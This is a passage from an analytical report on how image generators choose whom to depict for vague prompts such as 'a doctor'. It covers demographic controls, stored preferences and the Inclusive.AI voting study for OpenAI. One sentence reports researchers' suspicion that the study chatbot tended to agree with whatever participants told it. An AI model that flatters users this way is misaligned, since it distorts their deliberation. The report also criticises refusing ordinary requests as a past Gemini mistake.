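Leaving out the face works for an article about vaccines, where gloved hands and a syringe are enough, but not for a portrait. Simple drawings can still show gender, even when they obscure ethnicity. De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFUSIONWORLDVIEWER*, describe a designer who asked for a young child doing a science experiment, in the style of a "blobby illustration". The child looked like a boy in all five pictures. Three of the boys had light skin, and the style made the ethnicity of the other two unclear.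 Hiding faces by default would also be a problem across many pictures, because a system that did so whenever a request didn't say whom to show would hardly ever give its doctors faces.

### Guessing from context and remembering preferences

The conversation often makes clear whom to show. If a user has spent an hour writing a story about Dr Amina Yusuf and then requests "a picture of the doctor", the model doesn't need to ask who the doctor is. The user's location is weaker evidence, since a teacher in Berlin may be preparing a lesson about Japan.

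Context can also trigger a stereotype. A participant in De Simone and colleagues' study, who grew up in Kenya, asked for an image of a female Maasai warrior herding cattle in Nairobi. He thought the women looked right, but the background showed a savanna instead of the city skyline he expected. The generator apparently gave more weight to "Maasai" than to "Nairobi". Users can correct such mistakes more easily if the system shows what it inferred and from which words.

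A stored preference saves frequent users from answering the same question repeatedly. A teacher in Nairobi could specify once that the people in her pictures should look Kenyan unless she asks otherwise. POET can also learn preferences from the pictures a user likes and dislikes.

Learning demographic preferences from users' choices is risky, because people choose pictures for many reasons. Someone who picks a picture of a male doctor for its lighting has expressed no preference about gender. If each set contains three men and one woman, a user who chooses at random will pick a man 75% of the time. A system that treats this as a preference for men will show more of them, and the user will then pick men even more often, which will seem to confirm the preference.

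An explicit setting avoids that mistake but can still be wrong for the next task. A designer may need Kenyan pupils on Monday and Norwegian fishermen on Tuesday, so it makes more sense to store the setting with the project than with the person. Guessing from the user's race or gender would be worse. The people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed wanted to find someone like themselves among the pictures of their country, but that doesn't mean they wanted every doctor to look like them.

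### Letting the user set the mix

Someone who needs 20 pictures can tell the system which mix of people to show. De Simone and colleagues built DiffusionWorldViewer, a tool that makes five pictures with Stable Diffusion and shows the share of each gender, race and age group as bars. The user can ask for an even mix or the mix in the US population, select particular groups, or move a slider from the generator's default towards an even mix. For each picture, the software randomly selects whom to show according to the chosen shares and steers the generator towards that selection.

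All 18 participants in the study found it hard to choose whom the images should show. Five picked the US population and five selected the groups themselves. Four couldn't decide between the US population and an even mix, because they weren't sure whether to show the real world or an ideal one. When using the controls, participants faced the same dispute about fairness that developers do, with no more help in resolving it. But some knew exactly what they wanted. The participant from Kenya used the tool to make pictures of Black women running a Silicon Valley start-up. Getting people who looked like him or his friends had previously taken a lot of trial and error, and he called the tool "a game changer".

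The presets could also produce implausible pictures. The even mix covers nine age groups, three of them under 20, so it calls for a third of the CEOs to be children or teenagers. When the designer applied it to the science experiment, one of the children turned into an older woman. A preset should vary only what the request leaves open. Participants also noticed that the classifier often got race wrong and that people in the edited pictures looked less realistic.

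Varif.ai lets users choose which traits to control. If a user enters "ethnicity", a language model suggests categories, which the user can change. A bar chart shows how many pictures fall into each category. The user then adjusts the bars and generates a new set. The software samples a category for each picture and adds it to that picture's prompt.

Michelessa and colleagues had 20 people try to make varied sets of pictures of doctors, birds or cars. On a measure of how much the pictures in a set differ, the original sets averaged 0.35. The sets averaged 0.45 when people could only edit the prompt and 0.65 when they used Varif.ai. One participant who used only prompts got crowds of diverse doctors instead of one doctor per picture. Varif.ai avoids this by giving each picture its own category.

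Participants averaged 10.2 minutes on the task with Varif.ai and 6.3 minutes without it. The researchers treat the extra time as a sign of engagement, which is reasonable for their imaginary user, an illustrator looking for ideas for a children's book. For someone who needs one slide, the extra four minutes are a delay about 30 times as long as an eight-second question.

Diversifying prompts automatically did not replace user control. When GPT-4o or another language model diversified the prompts, the pictures were more varied than most participants' sets. But they poorly matched an even mix of the traits that participants most often wanted to vary, especially for doctors, where Varif.ai came closer.

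Varif.ai and DiffusionWorldViewer both choose groups at random, so a small set of images may not match the intended shares. A participant in De Simone and colleagues' study suggested setting a fixed number for each group instead, as Nizam and Davis's system does. It uses a language model to look up the shares for a job, cite its sources, rate its confidence and write a separate prompt for each group. In their example, the target for doctors is 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other.

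In a set of four, those shares round to two white doctors, one Asian doctor, one from another group and no Black doctors. Someone who always asks for four pictures would never see a Black doctor, whereas picking each doctor at random in proportion to the shares would include at least one in 21% of sets. A system could get the benefits of both methods by always including two white doctors and filling the other two places at random, using what remains of each group's share as the odds. The average over many sets would then match the target.

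The sources are probably more useful than the confidence rating, because a user can check them, while a language model can rate a wrong answer highly. Nizam and Davis say that their system doesn't prevent users from choosing a biased target.

### Objections to asking

Asking "What race should the doctor be?" could offend people, or make race the subject of a picture that was about medicine. A list of races to choose from could be worse for anyone whose group it omits or misnames. Neither Hahn and colleagues nor M R and colleagues tested this, so we don't know how many users would mind.

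A system rarely needs to ask about race by name. "What should the doctor look like?" lets the user mention skin tone, glasses or nothing at all. After training, M R and colleagues' model asked more open questions like this and fewer yes-or-no ones, though people's answers became about 17 words longer. Asking about the picture's purpose, such as whether it is for a particular place or organisation, may be even more informative. An optional control is the least intrusive approach, since only people who open it see any categories.

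Anyone who skips the question still gets a picture of a person of some race. One of De Simone and colleagues' participants said, "A non-choice is a choice." That is a good argument for making the controls easy to find, but it doesn't require the system to ask everyone.

Another worry is that users will choose stereotypes. One participant feared that people would use DiffusionWorldViewer to make degrading pictures of minorities, and another that companies would fake diversity instead of hiring a wider range of people. A third was building a dataset for detecting suspicious behaviour outside people's homes and tried the prompt "A photo of a suspicious person". If he chose the wrong mix of people, even by accident, software trained on the pictures could flag people of one race as suspicious.

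Users can already type "a white doctor", so controls mostly make such choices quicker. Refusing ordinary requests like this would repeat one of Gemini's mistakes. But controls also make it easier to produce skewed pictures in bulk. DiffusionWorldViewer's slider is a partial safeguard because it moves only towards an even mix, so it can't exaggerate the default skew. Letting users select the groups directly removes that protection, but De Simone and colleagues kept the option to give people more control. A developer could allow direct selection for pictures of doctors but not for pictures of suspects.

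Stored preferences raise privacy concerns. A setting such as "show Black women" describes the people to be pictured, but others could take it, perhaps wrongly, as information about the user. European Union law gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin. A system can reduce the risk by storing only what users enter deliberately, limiting it to one project, and letting them see and delete it. It shouldn't try to work out a user's race from a name or photograph.

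When a program requests 5,000 pictures overnight, nobody is there to answer a question, but the system can instead let the developer set the target shares once. The mix is also easiest to get right in large batches, because rounding hardly matters (5.8% of 5,000 is 290 pictures). Nizam and Davis's system saves the target and its sources with the prompts. A bulk service could do the same, so that whoever receives the pictures can see the target mix.

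## What did people choose when they voted on how the model should decide?

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) suggested eight questions the teams could put to the public. One concerned underspecified prompts like "a CEO," "a doctor," or "a nurse," which a model can answer with either varied or similar people. The teams could ask how models should balance the two and which factors should come first.

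OpenAI wrote that the experiments were not meant to be binding, at least for the time being, and that better methods of reaching answers mattered more than the answers themselves. A team could therefore succeed by running a good vote, whatever the result.

In Inclusive.AI, a study led from the University of Illinois, people gave the most support to an image model that learns each user's preferences and the least to leaving the model as it is. Blind participants, however, supported adding tags to requests about as much as having the model learn their preferences. The early results are in an interim report to OpenAI, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues' *Inclusive.AI*. A fuller version appeared in Scientific Reports in March 2026 as Sharma, Potter and colleagues' *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*.

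### From one picture to four options

The researchers wanted to hear from groups that AI companies seldom consult. The published study included 102 participants from the Global South, in countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and 75 blind people in the United States.

Each participant began by chatting with an AI about a picture that DALL-E had made of a nurse helping a CEO. The AI asked whether they would want the scene presented differently, then asked follow-up questions about their answer. Next, they could discuss the subject with other participants in an online forum. Finally, they voted on a proposal to update the model, which had four options:

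- Leave the current model unchanged.
- Draw on "additional user information".
- Keep track of each user's preferences and follow them.
- Attach flags or tags to requests.

The researchers drew these options from what participants had said in the chats and discussions. People voted on how the model should decide the nurse's gender, so someone who wanted more male nurses could not vote for that outcome.

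The options are also vague, so two people who chose the same one may have had different systems in mind. "Additional user information" could mean the user's country or the user's race, and most people would feel differently about the two. The tags could be labels that users type themselves or ones that the system adds. The second and third options overlap, since a preference is a kind of information about the user.

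### How the votes counted

The researchers borrowed their voting methods from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote with digital tokens and record the results on a blockchain. They randomly assigned participants to one of four arrangements, each pairing one of two ways of counting votes with one of two ways of handing out tokens.

In weighted voting, each token is one vote, and people can divide their tokens among the options as they like. The researchers usually call this "ranked voting", although participants didn't simply put the options in order. In quadratic voting, the number of votes for an option is the square root of the tokens a person spends on it:

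votes = √tokens

One vote for an option takes one token, two votes take four and three votes take nine, so each extra vote takes more tokens than the last.

Suppose ten people have 100 tokens each. Four put all their tokens on tracked preferences. The other six each put 64 tokens on tags and 36 on the current model.

| Method | Tracked preferences | Tags | Current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted voting | 400 votes | 384 votes | 216 votes |
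| Quadratic voting | 40 votes | 48 votes | 36 votes |

The same ten people choose tracked preferences under one method and tags under the other.

The example also casts doubt on one reason Sharma and colleagues adopted quadratic voting, which is that it can strengthen a minority that cares a lot about an issue. The four people with the strongest preference win under weighted voting and lose under quadratic voting. Quadratic voting helps such a minority mainly when there are several proposals, because, as *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) explains, people can then give more votes to the proposals that matter most to them. Inclusive.AI had only one proposal. The published paper also reports that quadratic voting gave marginalised people more influence than one person, one vote would have, but none of the four arrangements used one person, one vote.

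Participants received tokens either in equal shares or in a 20/80 split, in which a fifth of them, like early adopters of a new technology, received 80% of the tokens. Each member of that fifth has 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. With weighted voting, the favoured fifth casts 80% of the votes. Quadratic voting protects people with few tokens in this case, because 16 times the tokens give only four times the votes. If each participant puts all their tokens on one option, the favoured fifth casts half the votes.

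### Where the tokens went

The table gives the average percentage of tokens that people put on each option.

| Group and arrangement | People | Current model | User information | Tracked preferences | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 26 | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Global South, weighted, equal | 27 | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
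| Global South, weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind, quadratic, equal | 20 | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Blind, quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind, weighted, equal | 18 | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind, weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Most of the rows add up to less than 100%, one of them to only 84%, possibly because some people left tokens unspent.

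According to the interim report's abstract, different arrangements produced different winners, but the report's table shows tracked preferences ahead in all four. The table covers only the Global South participants. In the published paper, tags came first among blind participants in three arrangements, and tracked preferences came first in the fourth.

This does not show that the arrangement changed the result. Each row describes a different group of about 20 people, so each average has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. In the first three rows for blind participants, tags led tracked preferences by only two to five points. Averaged over all 75 blind participants, the two options were practically tied, with 34% for tracked preferences and 33% for tags. In the Global South, tracked preferences had a clearer lead of 32% to 24%.

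The averages also differ from the vote count because they weight everyone equally. In a 20/80 arrangement with 18 people, about four people held most of the tokens, so an option could lead in the table and still lose the vote if those four disliked it.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the arrangements affected how people divided their tokens. In the Global South, the voting method had a statistically significant effect, mainly because people put about 11 percentage points less on user information under quadratic voting. The effect was no longer significant when the test allowed the voting method and the distribution of tokens to influence each other. Among blind participants, the researchers call the effect of the token distribution significant, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold.

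The most consistent finding is the low support for the current model, which came last in seven of the eight rows and received about 12% of the tokens overall, less than half of an even share. But the proposal was called "Update Current AI Model", and participants had just discussed stereotypes in a picture, so some may have felt they were expected to want a change.

Blind participants put more of their tokens on tags than people in the Global South did. Perhaps they wanted to specify a person's appearance in the request because the finished picture would be harder for them to check. The researchers did not test this.

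### The reasons people gave

In the discussions, both groups accepted some stereotypes. A participant from the Global South had seen that almost all nurses were women and thought anyone who wanted a different picture could ask for it. An American argued that pictures should reflect statistics and a female nurse made sense because "86% of nurses are women". A few people put representation ahead of statistical accuracy.

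This is close to what Richter and colleagues found when they asked Americans to choose among pictures with different numbers of women. It fits less well with the published paper's discussion section, which describes the US participants as less tolerant of pictures that show nurses as women. The quotations in the paper support a narrower difference. People in the Global South were content with moderate variety and some inaccuracy, and one of them asked for "common representations to not puzzle the user". Americans more often wanted a picture to be either accurate or openly inaccurate.

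Participants also wanted several pictures to choose from, including the American who cited the share of women among nurses. Another suggested varying sex and race at random across the set. Others wanted to change one part of a picture without losing the rest, or to read why the model had drawn it that way. The process was compared to painting, where an artist returns to the canvas and adds details as ideas develop.

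The ballot's four options left out two obvious alternatives, showing several pictures and asking a clarifying question, even though the study's own chatbot was already asking such questions. Without them, tracked preferences may have attracted people who wanted more control over each picture. The vote can't show how tracked preferences would have fared against either alternative.

Some objections had nothing to do with the nurse's gender. One participant in the Global South thought that the nurse stood too close to the CEO, and that the scene would look more normal if they weren't touching or if the CEO were a patient. The researchers found no such comments among the Americans. Changing only the gender or race of the two people would not have fixed this problem.

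Participants feared that if a model fits its pictures too closely to one person's profile, that person could see fewer cultures, races and experiences. They also feared that the company could misuse the personal data it needs for personalisation. Both fears apply directly to tracked preferences, the option with the most tokens overall. The researchers don't report how many people raised these fears, so we can't tell whether the supporters of tracking had considered the risks and accepted them or hadn't thought of them.

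Discussion with other people brought out more disagreement than chats with AI did. Sharma and colleagues suggest the chatbot may have tended to agree with whatever people told it. Many participants said that talking to others helped them understand the issue but that they still voted according to their own preferences.

### Who voted

The sources give three different totals for the number of participants. The interim report gives 183, with 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The published paper gives 177, because it counts 75 in the second round. The project's web page, the University of Illinois' *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235 without a breakdown. The researchers also ran a pilot with 56 people, but adding them to the other totals gives 239 or 233, so the pilot doesn't fully explain the difference. The published figure is the best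 to use because it matches the table of votes. All three totals are well below the 500 participants that OpenAI had asked each team to involve.

The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, a Facebook page and direct messages. About 77% of the participants were under 35, 60% were men, 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, and just over half used AI tools almost every day. These percentages are approximate, since the two reports give the same ones for different totals. When the project began, the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2023) announced that the project would also work with teenagers and older adults, but the study admitted only adults, most of them young.

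Participants also had to be users of generative AI. That suits a vote about how a tool should treat its users, but it leaves out people who only see the pictures. Those people may care more about the overall mix than about anyone's stored preferences. A sample of frequent users may also be unusually comfortable with a model that tracks them. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some of the other grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

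The vote is therefore decent evidence that young, educated AI users in these two groups don't want the model left as it was in 2023. It is weak evidence for choosing tracked preferences over tags, and no evidence about which mix of people they would want the model to show by default.

### What OpenAI took from it

None of the other nine teams seems to have focused on how people are depicted. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed all ten projects and interviewed members of several teams. The closest project was Ubuntu-AI, which worked with African artists to develop an image generator designed to trace its pictures to the artists whose work it had used, and to credit or pay them. Most of the others dealt with text or general rules. The Philippine news organisation Rappler, for example, asked how AI systems should behave and collected 95 policy ideas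 in 15 sessions.

Moats and Ganguly criticise the programme for assuming that the public should help adjust one general model, using one procedure for every subject. They would rather people helped build smaller systems for particular uses. Their criticism applies well to requests for a nurse or a CEO, since a hospital in Dhaka and a textbook publisher in Chicago may need different defaults. Tracked preferences would partly answer this objection by giving different users different pictures.

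In January 2024, OpenAI published what it had learned from the ten projects. Its lesson from Inclusive.AI was about voting rather than pictures. OpenAI wrote that people see a voting method as more democratic and fair if it records how strongly they feel and gives everyone an equal say.

The second half of that lesson has better support than the first. Participants with equal voting power were much less likely to think that the distribution of power could produce unexpected outcomes, scoring almost a full point lower on a five-point scale. People rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer than weighted voting, but gave it slightly lower scores for participatory democracy and civil liberties, and also for liberal democracy, though that last difference was not quite significant. In a later experiment with the same four arrangements, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues,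 2024) had 114 Americans vote on how AI should interpret a video of a presidential debate, and quadratic voting strengthened their sense of liberal democracy.

OpenAI also reported that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, which is a reason not to treat a single vote as final. It set up a team called Collective Alignment to build public input into its models.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) was the first large result of that work. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual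 or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI did not describe whom to show in a picture as a main area of disagreement.

OpenAI later aimed for GPT-4o to eventually fit its pictures to each user's location. Of the four options on the ballot, this is closest to using additional user information, which received about 21% of the tokens, compared with 33% for tracked preferences, the voters' top choice.
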